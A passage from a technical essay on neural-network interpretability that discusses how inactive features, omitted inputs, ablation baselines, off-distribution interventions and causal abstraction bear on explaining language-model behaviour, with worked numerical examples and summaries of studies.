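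Batson is one of the study's authors. Karpathy is a well-known deep learning researcher, and the model credited him with a famous image recognition paper that other people wrote. His name weakly activated several of the features that Jordan's had activated, which suppressed the apology even though the model didn't know the answer.

The intervention on the Batkin prompt is a counterfactual test of an absence. The features were already inactive, so Lindsey and colleagues activated them instead of ablating them, and the model stopped apologizing. It had declined in part because these features were inactive.

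The active "unknown name" features can explain the refusal, but to explain why they were active for Batkin and not for Jordan, we still have to mention the features that were inactive for Batkin. The "unknown name" features behave like the NOT gate, firing on a name unless something suppresses them, so they turn an absence into a signal that later parts of the network can use.

Activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt, however, was not enough to make the model decline. The interventions also had to be quite strong compared with the features' activations on the original prompts, so we can't conclude that the model would have named a sport for Batkin if its known-answer features had been only as active as they were for Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues infer that they have found only part of the mechanism. They give most weight to changes in the model's output, because their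 way of intervening guarantees some of the predicted changes in other features. They also caution that attribution graphs give them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

### What an attribution graph leaves out

The graph for the Batkin prompt attributes the apology to features for the assistant format, first names and the tokens of the name. Apart from the surname, all of this is also in the Jordan prompt, so, as with the NOT gate, the output is attributed mainly to what is always present. The known-entity features, whose inactivity makes the difference, don't appear because the graphs include only active features by default.

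On the Jordan prompt, the "can't answer" features are inactive or weak. A graph that starts from the answer "Basketball" and includes only active features can therefore omit the suppression of the model's tendency to decline. Lindsey and colleagues found this suppression by tracing back from the "can't answer" features instead.

The Anthropic researchers acknowledge this limitation. They say that to explain why a model made something up, we need to know what kept its "can't answer" features off. They can add an inactive feature to a graph if they already suspect it matters, but this gives up one of the method's main attractions, its ability to find mechanisms nobody had thought of.

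Mapping the connections between features across all prompts doesn't solve the problem either. Many connections in such a map exist in the weights but play no real part in the computation. Keeping only connections between features that are often active together would help remove them, but it would also remove important inhibitory connections, because a feature that reliably suppresses another is never active at the same time.

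The open-source software has the same restriction. The *circuit-tracer* library, which builds attribution graphs, computes the direct effect of "each non-zero transcoder feature" on other features and on the logits, according to its PyPI page. Users can also set features to any value and observe the output. This lets them test an absence they already suspect is a cause, but inactive features to test won't appear in the graph.

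### Thirty million candidates

Researchers usually train such dictionaries so that a few hundred features are active on each token. If 300 of the 30 million are active, 99.999% are inactive. Many of these would change the output if activated. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed its Texas features and activated features for California, it answered "Sacramento". Features for places that aren't US states could also change the answer, but they had to be activated more strongly.

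So "Austin" depended on the California features being inactive, at least with the Texas features turned off. The same could be said of features for the other 48 states, for French, for poetry and for refusing requests. The inactivity of the California features is like the Queen of England's failure to water someone's plants. The answer might have been different if those features had fired, but nobody who asked why the model said "Austin" would want to hear about them.

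Testing every silent feature once is feasible. At a thousand runs per second, 30 million runs take a little over eight hours, though that covers only one token position and one injection strength. A bigger problem is that the search would probably return an enormous list of features that all pass the test. Injecting activity into silent components as well as ablating active ones, as Mueller advises, finds causes that ablation misses, but it doesn't determine which of them belong in an explanation.

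The Anthropic researchers expect to narrow the list mainly by comparing pairs of prompts. For the Batkin prompt, they looked only at features that were active for either Batkin or Jordan. If each prompt activates 300 features and they share 200, only the 100 features that are active for Jordan but silent for Batkin remain to be tested. The comparison also narrows the question to why the model declined to answer about Batkin when it answered about Jordan.

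A different comparison would produce a different list. If we compared the Batkin prompt with the same question in French, the inactive features would include those for French, and their inactivity would explain why the apology was in English. Neither list is correct in general, so anyone who claims that a model relies on an absence should specify the comparison case.

They also suggest looking for inactive features that are "one ablation away" from being active, meaning that they would fire if we removed one feature that is currently on. This should work well for the Jordan prompt, where removing the known-answer features would let the "can't answer" group fire. It wouldn't find the known-entity features on the Batkin prompt, because no other feature was suppressing them. They were inactive only because the prompt had no familiar name to activate them.

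The connection weights could provide a cheap first filter. The usual score for a feature's effect on a later one multiplies the connection by the feature's current activation, which is zero for every silent feature. We could use the activation that the feature typically has when it does fire:

potential effect = connection weight × typical activation

In the NOT gate this gives −1 × 1 = −1, which is how much the output would fall if x fired. The score would discard inactive features that have no strong connection to the outcome. It would keep the other states in the Dallas example, so we would still need a comparison prompt.

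Finally, we can restrict the strength of the injection. A large enough change to almost any part of a model will alter its output, so we should count a feature's inactivity as a cause only if setting the feature to a value it takes on real text changes the output. The most convincing test of the known-answer features would set them to their Jordan-prompt values while the model processes the Batkin prompt, and vice versa. If the model then answered about Batkin and declined to answer about Jordan, we would have much better reason to treat these features' inactivity on the Batkin prompt as a cause than we have for randomly chosen features.

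### Whether models notice missing text

The missing item can also be part of the input. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can tell what someone has deleted from a document. Each model was given an original and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and was asked to list what was missing. The 4,302 examples are poems, sequences of numbers and GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to software). The F1 score combines the share of missing items that the model found with the share of its listed items that were missing, and a perfect score is 100.

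A short program could solve the task, but the best of the 14 models tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged only 71.2. It scored 95.4 on numbers, 87.3 on poems and 30.9 on pull requests, where no model scored above 40. Insertions were much easier to find. When Fu and colleagues added lines about Harry Potter instead of deleting lines, three of the models scored nearly 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on pull requests.

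They suggest that the reason lies in attention. At each position, an attention head forms a query, compares it with a key at every position it can see, and takes most of its information from the positions whose keys match best. A deleted line leaves no position behind and therefore no key, so there is nothing at the gap for a head to attend to. To test this idea, they put a marker wherever they had deleted something:

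| Model | Gaps unmarked | Gaps marked with ten underscores | Gaps marked "missing line" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 81.3 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5 | 46.5 | 52.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 54.5 | 62.1 |

Their hypothesis predicts this improvement, but the improvement isn't strong evidence for it, because a marker would help any reader by showing where each gap is and how many there are. The deleted line is also still in the original document, so a head can attend to it there. The model then needs to detect that the line has no match in the copy. A network can compute this like a NOT gate, with a unit that fires unless a match inhibits it. The "unknown name" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku do something similar for people's names. Transformers can therefore represent some absences.

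A more likely difficulty is that the model has to check each line of the original separately, whereas a line about Harry Potter stands out in a poem without a search. Models that reasoned before answering often wrote several times as much text as the document contained, and Fu and colleagues suspect they were trying to reconstruct it. Reasoning raised scores by only about 8% on average for the two models tested both with and without it.

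These scores are from 2025, and the benchmark's official page, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still ranks no later models. A results site lists two runs from May 2026 under the heading *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)*. Both score 100 on numbers and at least 98.6 on poems, which would mean two of the benchmark's three parts are essentially solved. On pull requests, the third part, they score 44.7 and 23.4.

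Wizwand, which runs the site, attributes both results to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model than the Claude 3.7 Sonnet that scored 73.5 on poems in the original study. Either the label is wrong or the test was easier. Both runs used evaluation software generated from the AbsenceBench paper, one directly and the other through a standard format for describing benchmarks that *Croissant Tasks* (2026) proposed. Since the same model supposedly produced both results, the 21-point gap on pull requests may come from how the software rebuilt the test.

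Recent models still have trouble with other kinds of absence. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tests models on pictures edited to remove an essential part of an object. Nine models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, correctly answered that the part wasn't visible in 39.6% to 70.1% of the 452 edited images, compared with 97.6% for human annotators. When the models were wrong, they more often answered that the part was clearly visible than that it was hard to see. On the original pictures, they were right at least 94% of the time.

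Having nothing to attend to can't fully explain these errors, because an edited picture still has pixels where the missing part used to be. The models may be relying on what such objects normally look like.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied a task where omissions can do harm. Some doctors use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, and a second language model, the judge, often checks the draft against the transcript. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes that differ by one error and measured how often a judge gave the flawed note the lower score, where guessing would score 0.5. Eight judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was added or altered content, but 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Rewording the instructions, taking votes and automatically optimizing the prompt didn't make the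 judges good enough at detecting omissions to be usable.

It helped to list the facts that the transcript establishes and then check whether each one appears in the note. This also narrows down which absences to consider. Every clinical note leaves out countless things, nearly all of them irrelevant, so a judge that must decide whether "anything" is missing has nothing specific to look for. With a list, it can search for one fact at a time.

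The improvement was modest. The more sensitive of two such methods flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the notes with nothing wrong. Neither method worked on notes that restated the deleted fact under another heading. In one example, an important finding was missing from the physical examination record, but the doctor's conclusion still referred to it, and none of the methods flagged the note.

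## What replaces the part that is removed

After a researcher deletes an attention head, the later parts of the network still receive some value in place of the head's output. This value, called the baseline, defines what "without the head" means. The effect of removing a component is therefore always the difference between how the model behaves with the component's original output and how it behaves with the baseline.

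Suppose a unit computes y = ReLU(x − 1), where x is the output of an earlier component. On the prompt we want to explain, x is 3 and y is 2. If we replace x with 0, y falls to 0. If we replace it with 2, y falls to 1, and if we replace it with 4, y rises to 3. The effect on y of x being 3 is therefore +2, +1 or −1, depending on which value replaces it.

### Five baselines

Researchers mostly choose among five replacements:

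- Zero ablation sets the output to 0.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of prompts.
- Resample ablation uses its output on another prompt, drawn at random.
- Matched-counterfactual ablation uses its output on a partner prompt that differs only in the relevant respect, as "The managers" differs from "The manager".
- Optimal ablation uses whichever constant damages the model's performance least.

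Suppose x is 0, 1, 3 and 4 on four prompts, and that the prompts form two matched pairs, 0 with 1 and 3 with 4. On the prompt where x is 3, the five methods give these results:

| Method | Replacement for x | New y | Change in y | Average squared error, all four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | −2 | 3.25 |
| Mean | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1.75 |
| Resample | 0, 1, 3 or 4 | 1.25 on average | −0.75 on average | 3.38 |
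| Matched counterfactual | 4 | 3 | +1 | 0.50 |
| Optimal | 2.25 | 1.25 | −0.75 | 1.69 |

The error in the last column is the squared difference between the new y and the original y. Resampling has the largest error, although it uses only values that x really takes, because the value usually belongs to the wrong prompt. The matched counterfactual has the smallest error because each partner resembles the original, so the replacement still shows whether x was high or low.

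### Missing information and wrong information

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing a component's output can harm a model's performance. The replacement deletes the information the component conveyed about the prompt, and it may also insert false information about the prompt, which the paper calls spoofing. Li and Janson argue that a measure of the component's importance should count only the deletion. They therefore ask how well the model could have performed if the component's output had carried no information about the prompt.

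Optimal ablation replaces the removed part with the constant that gives the lowest average loss. Any other replacement that ignores the input is either a constant or a random mixture of constants, and a mixture's average loss can't be lower than that of its best constant. So no other method that removes all information about the input can do less damage. This doesn't apply to matched counterfactuals, because their value depends on the prompt.

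Li and Janson compared the methods on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. They attribute the additional damage from the other methods to spoofing. Optimal ablation also ranked the components in nearly the same order as matched counterfactuals, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for zero ablation.

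*Beyond Importance* (2026) also supports this. It tested GPT-2 small on recalling facts and examined two groups of components closely. Both groups scored higher when it replaced their content with content from another prompt than when it deleted their content, using either zeros or averages. Wrong information can evidently disturb a model more than missing information.

The choice of baseline also affects which circuits look adequate. When Li and Janson replaced everything outside a 1,000-edge circuit with optimal constants, the circuit's predictions differed from the full model's by 32% less than with matched counterfactuals and 88% less than with resampling. They conclude that small circuits explain more of the behavior than earlier tests suggested. One could object that the constants themselves produce some of the behavior. Researchers fit them to the task, so they could, for instance,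 make names in general more likely, an effect the circuit alone doesn't produce.

### The baseline sets the question

Suppose a component outputs 5 on every prompt. Its mean is 5, every resampled value is 5, and 5 is an optimal constant, so mean, resample and optimal ablation all measure no effect. Only zero ablation can show that the model fails without the component.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found such a case in a tiny transformer whose weights come from a written program instead of training. The program reports what proportion of the characters so far are x's. One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input, so resampling leaves this information intact while zeroing destroys it. Earlier researchers had included the connection in the correct circuit but tested search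 algorithms that relied on resampling, so the algorithms missed it. When Miller and colleagues graded the algorithms against the circuit needed under resampling, all three recovered it perfectly.

They draw the same distinction for the Mary-and-John task. They recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes the model predict a name next, and mean ablation if the question is only how the model chooses between the names.

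The original circuit recovered 87% of the model's lead for the right name. In Miller and colleagues' tests, this score fell when they resampled activations instead of averaging them, and it rose with the number of prompts they averaged over. When they ablated individual connections at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%. Even with a fixed method, scores varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

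*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) puts the difference between zeros and means in a formula. A head's output is its average plus a part that depends on the input:

output = average + deviation on this prompt

Zero ablation removes both a head's average output and its deviation from that average, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. In the study's preliminary tests, mean ablation of two different groups of heads each lowered a model's score from about 60 to about 50, so the study switched to zero ablation to see what happens when a group is completely off. That is a legitimate question, but any difference that appears only under zero ablation may come from the heads' constant output rather than from how they process the prompt.

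In many models, it hardly matters whether the removed part is replaced with zeros or with its average, because the averages are close to zero. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads that mattered most for grade-school mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B. The score dropped by 40.6 with zeros and 36.3 with averages, a difference smaller than the variation between test samples. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the drops in grammatical accuracy that the two methods cause. The drops correlated at 0.988 or above in most models, but at only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose average activations are often far from zero. Researchers therefore can't assume that the two methods agree in GPT-2 small, the model in which most of the best-known circuits were found.

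### This rather than that

Jonathan Schaffer's *Contrastive Causation* (2005) offers a way to reconcile the different results for our unit. He argues that a causal claim has four parts: the cause, the effect, and an alternative to each. In our unit, x being 3 rather than 0 caused y to be 2 rather than 0, and x being 3 rather than 4 caused y to be 2 rather than 3. These claims can both be true because they use different alternatives, and "x caused y" is incomplete until we specify them.

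A matched pair of prompts makes the contrast explicit. Resampling averages over many contrasts, and the average may describe none of them. Suppose y increases linearly with x, and x is 3. If we replace 3 with 2 half the time and with 4 the other half, the average change in y is zero, although every replacement changes y. Researchers who resample should therefore report the spread of the effects as well as their average.

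Hitchcock notices a related difficulty for variables with more than two values. Some changes to the cause may alter the effect while others do not, so we have to ask how much dependence, and what kind, causation requires. He thinks contrasts are relevant but gives no complete answer.

It is also too easy to find a contrast that makes something count as a cause. The plants died because the Queen stayed away rather than watering them, and almost any component would have changed the output if its value had been extreme. McDonald discusses a proposal that a causal model may represent only serious possibilities. If the Queen's watering the plants isn't one, her omission is left out of the model. But if it depends on us which possibilities are serious, then so does what counts as an actual cause, though the underlying pattern of dependence may not.

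With neural networks, we can use a less subjective standard. As with silent features, we can count a value as serious only if the component takes it on real text. In the example, 0 and 4 qualify but the mean of 2 doesn't, because x isn't 2 on any of the four prompts. The standard is still partly subjective, because the researcher chooses the text.

### Defaults, departures and norms

Another approach is to favor one contrast over the others. Hitchcock defines a variable's default as the value we would expect if we knew of no cause acting on it, and calls any other value deviant. People usually treat staying still as the default and bodily movements as deviant, and they feel that only deviant outcomes need explaining.

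He then proposes the principle that when everything that feeds into a variable has its default value, the variable does too. He thinks our judgments of causation closely follow counterfactual dependence when this principle holds throughout the network of paths from a candidate cause to its effect. Where it fails, we assume the model has left out something deviant.

We can check this on single units, taking 0 as the default. The unit ReLU(x − 1) obeys the principle because it outputs 0 when x is 0. When x is 3, it outputs 2, and that output depends on the value of x, so x is a cause. The NOT gate ReLU(1 − x) violates the principle because it outputs 1 when x is 0. The factor left out must be the bias of 1, but the bias is the same on every prompt, so it is odd to call it a departure from a default.

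*Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2015) builds normality into the definition of actual cause. A counterfactual test counts only if the situation it creates is at least as normal as the actual one. If silence is normal for a feature, then silencing it when it is active would be an acceptable test, but activating it when it is silent would not. This rule keeps the Queen's omission from counting as a cause. It would also exclude the test that showed why Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to name Michael Batkin's sport, because the researchers activated silent features for known answers and known entities.

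The philosopher Sarah McGrath appeals to norms more directly in *Causation by Omission* (2005). Roughly, an omission is a cause if the omitted act was supposed to happen. The gardener's failure to water the plants therefore counts as a cause and the Queen's doesn't, because only the gardener was supposed to water them.

This fits how engineers sometimes talk about failures. When the same model credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he didn't write, its "can't answer" features should have stopped it, so their weakness counts as a cause of the false answer. In the Batkin case, however, the known-entity features were supposed to be inactive because the name was unfamiliar. Their inactivity violated no norm and so wouldn't count as a cause, even though it helps explain why the model declined. Norms are useful for assigning fault, but an explanation based on them can leave out part of the mechanism.

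### Whether a network has defaults of its own

Zero is arguably the default value for some parts of a network. A ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its input is too low, and a sparse feature is zero on nearly every token. Mueller considers zero ablation unprincipled in general but makes an exception for units whose default is zero, such as sparse autoencoder features.

Even for neurons, whether zero is a normal output depends on the activation function. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained models that use sigmoid or softplus functions instead of the usual ones. The units in these models always output values above zero, so no input produces zero.

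A direction in the residual stream has no comparable resting point. As the dose scale for ablations showed, a signal can stop favoring either answer at a value well away from zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation for its main experiments but acknowledges that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component.

Hitchcock's account suggests a better default for the residual stream, namely the value it had before the current layer. He points out that in Newtonian physics an object's default velocity is the velocity it had a moment earlier, and the stream similarly passes unchanged through any layer that adds nothing. On this view, a component's default contribution is zero, even though zero isn't the stream's default.

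But Hitchcock also says that defaults can vary with the level of analysis. In everyday biology, people stay alive unless something kills them, while to a physiologist, the body must work constantly to stay alive. A silent head may be the default judging by the architecture alone, but training has adapted the later layers to a residual stream that includes the head's usual output. In a model the size of GPT-2 small, Oskin found that three quarters of what a layer adds to the stream is the same linear function of its input, whatever token the model is about to predict. Zeroing a whole layer removes this routine computation along with anything specific to the prompt.

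The same caution applies to one of Oskin's main results. Keeping only eight components at a position and zeroing all the others there was enough to preserve a prediction, whereas eight random components preserved none of the 115 predictions tested. But the original eight might not be enough if the others carried signals from another prompt instead of being zeroed.

### Reference inputs in attribution

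Attribution methods, which divide the credit for an output among the inputs, face the same choice under another name. Integrated gradients, a widely used method, moves the input gradually from a reference value to its actual value, averages the slope of the output along the way, and multiplies it by the distance:

credit = (actual value − reference value) × average slope

With a reference of 0, our unit's slope is 0 while x is below 1, then 1 as x goes from 1 to 3. The average slope is 2/3, so x gets a credit of 3 × 2/3 = 2. With a reference of 2 the credit is 1, and with a reference of 4 it is −1. These are the same three effects as before, with the sign reversed because the calculation runs from the reference to the actual value. With a reference of 3, the credit is 0.

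An input that equals its reference gets no credit, however much the output depends on it. If the reference for a photograph is a black image, no black pixel gets credit, even when the model recognizes the object by its black outline. A silent feature likewise gets no credit when the reference is zero. Averaging over several references makes this less likely, but it mixes contrasts, as resampling does.

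An attribution method that works well with one baseline may also do badly with another. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) ranked the parts of models with several methods and tested the rankings by replacing all but the top-ranked parts. Some gradient-based methods did well when the replacements were activations from a partner prompt but much worse when they were zeros.

### Values that never occur

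Two neurons could encode the hour as the position of the tip of a clock hand. They would output (0, 1) at noon and (1, 0) at three o'clock, and at every hour the tip would lie on a circle of radius 1. The average over all 12 hours would be (0, 0), the center of the clock, which the neurons never output.

Now let a and b be the two outputs, and let a later unit compute ReLU(1 − |a| − |b|). On the circle, |a| + |b| is at least 1, so the unit outputs 0. At the center it outputs 1. Mean ablation and zero ablation would therefore both switch on a unit that no real input can activate. Resampling both neurons together avoids this, because it only changes the hour. But if we copy only a from three o'clock into noon, we get (1, 1), and the hand becomes about 1.41 units long.

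*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025, for ICLR 2026) uses the last of these moves to show how easily interventions push activations outside a network's natural range. If the natural activations fill a disc, swapping one coordinate between two of them can produce a point outside the disc. The same is true of every convex shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes.

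Grant and colleagues then measured how far altered activations lie from natural ones, using the earth mover's distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. They tested three methods on language models. One adds the average difference between two conditions, another passes activations through a sparse autoencoder, and the third, distributed alignment search, swaps only the directions it has learned to associate with a variable. All three produced activations that were further from the natural ones than two natural samples are from each other. They stress that this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

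### When leaving the natural range does harm

Some departures are harmless because they don't affect anything downstream. If a layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, and the intervention adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh. In our example, y stays at 0 if we lower x from 0.5 to −5, even if x is never negative on real text. Whether a departure is harmless depends on the claim, because a change that doesn't affect the final output may still alter a layer in between.

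A departure can also produce the expected result for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues construct a network that adds the outputs of three ReLU units to get a score, and a positive score means class A. Natural members of class A activate only the first or second unit, and natural members of class B activate none. When they add the average difference between the classes to a B input, the score becomes positive, which seems to confirm that the network recognizes A by this difference. But for one of the two B inputs, the entire score comes from the third unit, which no natural input activates.

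As a check, they move the altered activation to the nearest mixture of natural A activations. The third unit turns off and the score returns to 0, which they take as confirmation that the effect came from outside the natural range. The check is weaker than it looks because the nearest mixture is the midpoint between the two natural A activations. That midpoint never occurs naturally, and the network doesn't classify it as A either.

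Harm can also stay hidden until the context changes. An extended version of the network still classifies the altered input as A in most contexts. When the context adds a signal of 0.8, the network classifies that input as a third class, C, although a signal of that size never produces C with natural inputs. Testing every context is impossible, so finding no harm on one set of prompts can't rule out such effects.

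Swapping a single coordinate can mislead even when each value is natural. Suppose the output is h₁ − h₂ plus the average of h₃ and h₄, and that h₁ and h₂ are always equal on real inputs. They then cancel and contribute nothing. One natural input has the values (1, 1, 1, 1) and an output of 1, and another has (3, 3, −1, −1) and an output of −1. Copying only h₂ from the second input into the first gives 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, exactly the output of the second input. A researcher might conclude that h₂ carries the decision, when in fact h₃ and h₄ do. (Grant and colleagues think such perfect cancellation is unlikely in practice.)

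### Keeping interventions realistic

Their remedy applies to methods that learn which directions to swap. It adds a penalty during the search when the altered activation is far from a target, the average of natural activations that have the intended values of all the variables. If we change the hour from noon to three and leave the day as Monday, the target is the average activation for three o'clock on Mondays.

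In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought altered activations closer to natural ones without making the swaps less accurate. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on the penalty alone cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was above 99% either way. It also helped the learned directions work on classes left out of the search.

Grant and colleagues say that shorter distances reduce the risk of hidden pathways but don't rule them out, and that they have no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones. The target is also still an average, so if natural activations with the same values lie on a curve, the penalty could pull the altered activation off it. Grant and colleagues also recommend reporting how far an intervention departs from natural activations and repeating it in different contexts. Checking which ReLU units switch on would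 have exposed the third unit in their example.

Such checks matter most for strong interventions. Grant and colleagues mention that Lindsey and colleagues multiplied some feature values by as much as 15.

### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want interpretability researchers to state what must be true for their data to support a causal conclusion, as econometricians do. They ask authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the strategy's assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed. They list three assumptions for activation patching: the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, patching doesn't activate dormant pathways, and the measured quantity reflects the property of interest.

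To show the need for this, Lin and Liu examined ten papers. None had a section devoted to such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five treated a good score on a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without explaining why. In a second audit, two people independently coded 30 papers and again found no dedicated section, but they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't have found one in the body of a paper. Lin and Liu also picked the first ten papers deliberately, so we can't infer from either audit how common the omission is.

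Miller and colleagues identify six choices researchers make when testing a circuit, including the replacement value (the baseline), the token positions, and whether to ablate whole components or single connections. They compared seven well-known studies and found that no two matched on all six.

The name movers in GPT-2 small are an example of why disclosure would be useful. Using the loss from ablating them to measure their normal contribution assumes that removing them doesn't activate anything else. The experiment that froze the backups showed that this assumption is false.

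## Causal abstraction as a test of reliance

Causal abstraction starts from a theory of what a network's components do, which ablation does not require. The researcher writes a small causal model of how the network might solve a task and specifies which parts of the network correspond to each variable in the model. She then checks whether changing a variable in the model has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. If it always does, the model is an abstraction of the network, meaning that it omits detail but gets the causal relations right.

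### A small model and an alignment

A common example is a task that psychologists use to study reasoning in children and animals. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. The answer is therefore True for (A, A, B, B) and for (A, B, C, D), but False for (A, B, C, C). An obvious small model has two intermediate variables:

- P := 1 if the first two objects match, otherwise 0
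- Q := 1 if the last two objects match, otherwise 0
- answer := True if P = Q, otherwise False

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, build a network by hand that works this way. Let its four inputs each be 0 or 1. Two neurons compare the first pair:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Neither neuron fires if the inputs match, and one fires if they differ. Two more neurons compare the second pair, and the later layers combine the results.

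An alignment links the small model to the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines it in two parts. First, the alignment matches each variable in the small model to a group of network components. The groups don't overlap, and any components left over have no counterpart in the small model. Second, each group has a rule that translates its activations into a value of the variable. Here P is matched to h₁ and h₂, and the rule sets P to 1 if h₁ = h₂ and 0 otherwise.

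The small model is an abstraction under this alignment if, for every input and every intervention that the alignment can translate,

translation of (network after the intervention) = small model after the translated intervention

### Interchange interventions

Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions, also called activation patching. They run the network on a base input, overwrite one group of components with the values it takes on a source input, and make the same swap in the small model.

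Suppose the base input is (A, A, B, B), where P and Q are both 1, and the source input is (A, B, C, D), where both are 0. Copying P from the source into the base gives P = 0 and Q = 1, so the small model predicts False. The network must therefore answer False after the swap, although it answers True on each input alone. Ordinary patching only tests whether the output changes, whereas here the small model predicts which swaps will change it.

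The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = (swaps after which the network's output matches the prediction) / (all swaps tested)

In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) calculate interchange intervention accuracy over all combinations of base and source inputs. They don't expect perfect scores from networks trained on complex tasks, and treat a lower score as a measure of approximate abstraction.

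### Searching for an alignment

Researchers rarely know in advance which components correspond to P. Trying every group of neurons takes too long, and neurons may be the wrong units anyway. Geiger, Wu and colleagues show this with a small network that computes "p and q":

- h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q
- h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q
- answer := True if h₁ + h₂ > 1.8

The network is right on all four inputs. If h₁ carried p, copying h₁ from the input (1, 1) into the input (0, 1) should make the answer True. But h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94, so the sum is 1.54 and the answer is still False. The swap fails because each neuron carries a mixture of p and q. If we rotate the pair (h₁, h₂) by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are exactly p and q. Swapping the first coordinate and rotating back then changes the answer to True, as it should.

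Distributed alignment search learns such rotations:

1. Rotate a layer's activations on the base and source inputs.
2. Overwrite some of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's.
3. Rotate the result back and let the rest of the network run.
4. Compare the output with the small model's prediction, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the error.

The network's own weights stay fixed. Grant and colleagues describe the method as activation patching in a new set of coordinates, some of which the researcher sets aside for activity that doesn't affect the behavior. In the original version, the researcher had to find by trial and error how many coordinates each variable needed. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) replaced this trial and error with a learned mask and applied the method to Alpaca, a much larger language model than those in the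 first study.

On the task with two pairs, Geiger, Wu and colleagues reached 100% accuracy for P and Q in the first layer of a trained network. The best groups of neurons from a brute-force search scored 60%, where guessing would score 50%. An alternative small model, whose only variable stored the first object, scored about 50% even with a learned rotation.

A perfect score can be misleading about what the coordinates contain. Geiger, Wu and colleagues also studied a language model that judges whether one sentence implies another, and found a perfect match for a variable that records whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". They then searched inside those coordinates and could split them almost perfectly into one part for each word's identity, so the model was storing the two words there rather than the relation between them. The same search found no such split in the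 network for matching pairs, which does seem to store whether the objects match.

### A bit stored twice

Suppose a network stores a bit x in two places and combines them with an OR gate:

- A := x
- B := x
- y := A or B

The small model has one intermediate variable, X := x, and the output is y := X. The hypothesis is that A alone carries X. There are four pairs of base and source inputs:

| x in the base | x in the source | Predicted y | y after swapping A | y after swapping A and B |
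|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Swapping A alone gives the predicted output in 75% of cases, and swapping A and B together gives it in 100%. Assigning X to the set {A, B} therefore fixes the shortfall, and the definition of an alignment allows this.

The 75% should be compared with the 50% that even an idle component would score, since the prediction comes true whatever we swap when the base and source have the same x. The score also depends on the mix of inputs. If x is 1 on 90% of them and we pair inputs at random, A scores 91% and an idle component scores 82%. Someone who accepts 91% as a good approximation will report that A carries x and miss B.

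Every failed swap here has x = 1 in the base and x = 0 in the source, which suggests that another component is keeping the output on. Adding components to the set one at a time may not find that component. If the network stores x three times, swapping one or two copies scores 75%, and only swapping all three scores 100%. A search that stops when the score stops rising would stop after the first copy.

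Sets can also be too large. Adding idle components to {A, B} leaves the score at 100%, and so does swapping the entire layer, because that reproduces the source's output. We should therefore look for the smallest set that works. A small model with several intermediate variables is also a harder test, because P and Q can't both be mapped to the whole layer.

Even the smallest set can include a component that never carries x. Suppose B is a backup instead of a duplicate, with B := x and not A. Swapping A still scores 75%, and swapping A and B still scores 100%. But B is 0 on every ordinary input, so copying its value from the source holds it at 0 and prevents it from taking over, as in the frozen-backup experiment. Swapping B alone distinguishes the two cases, since it scores 75% for a duplicate and 50% for a backup, the same as for an idle component.

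The small model also doesn't show whether y survives the loss of A, which an engineer may need to know. A finer model with separate variables for A and B does show this, and it passes all the same swaps. Both models are correct, at different levels of detail. Merging A and B into one variable turns the finer model into the small one, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues include this kind of merging among the basic steps of abstraction.

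### Absence as a value

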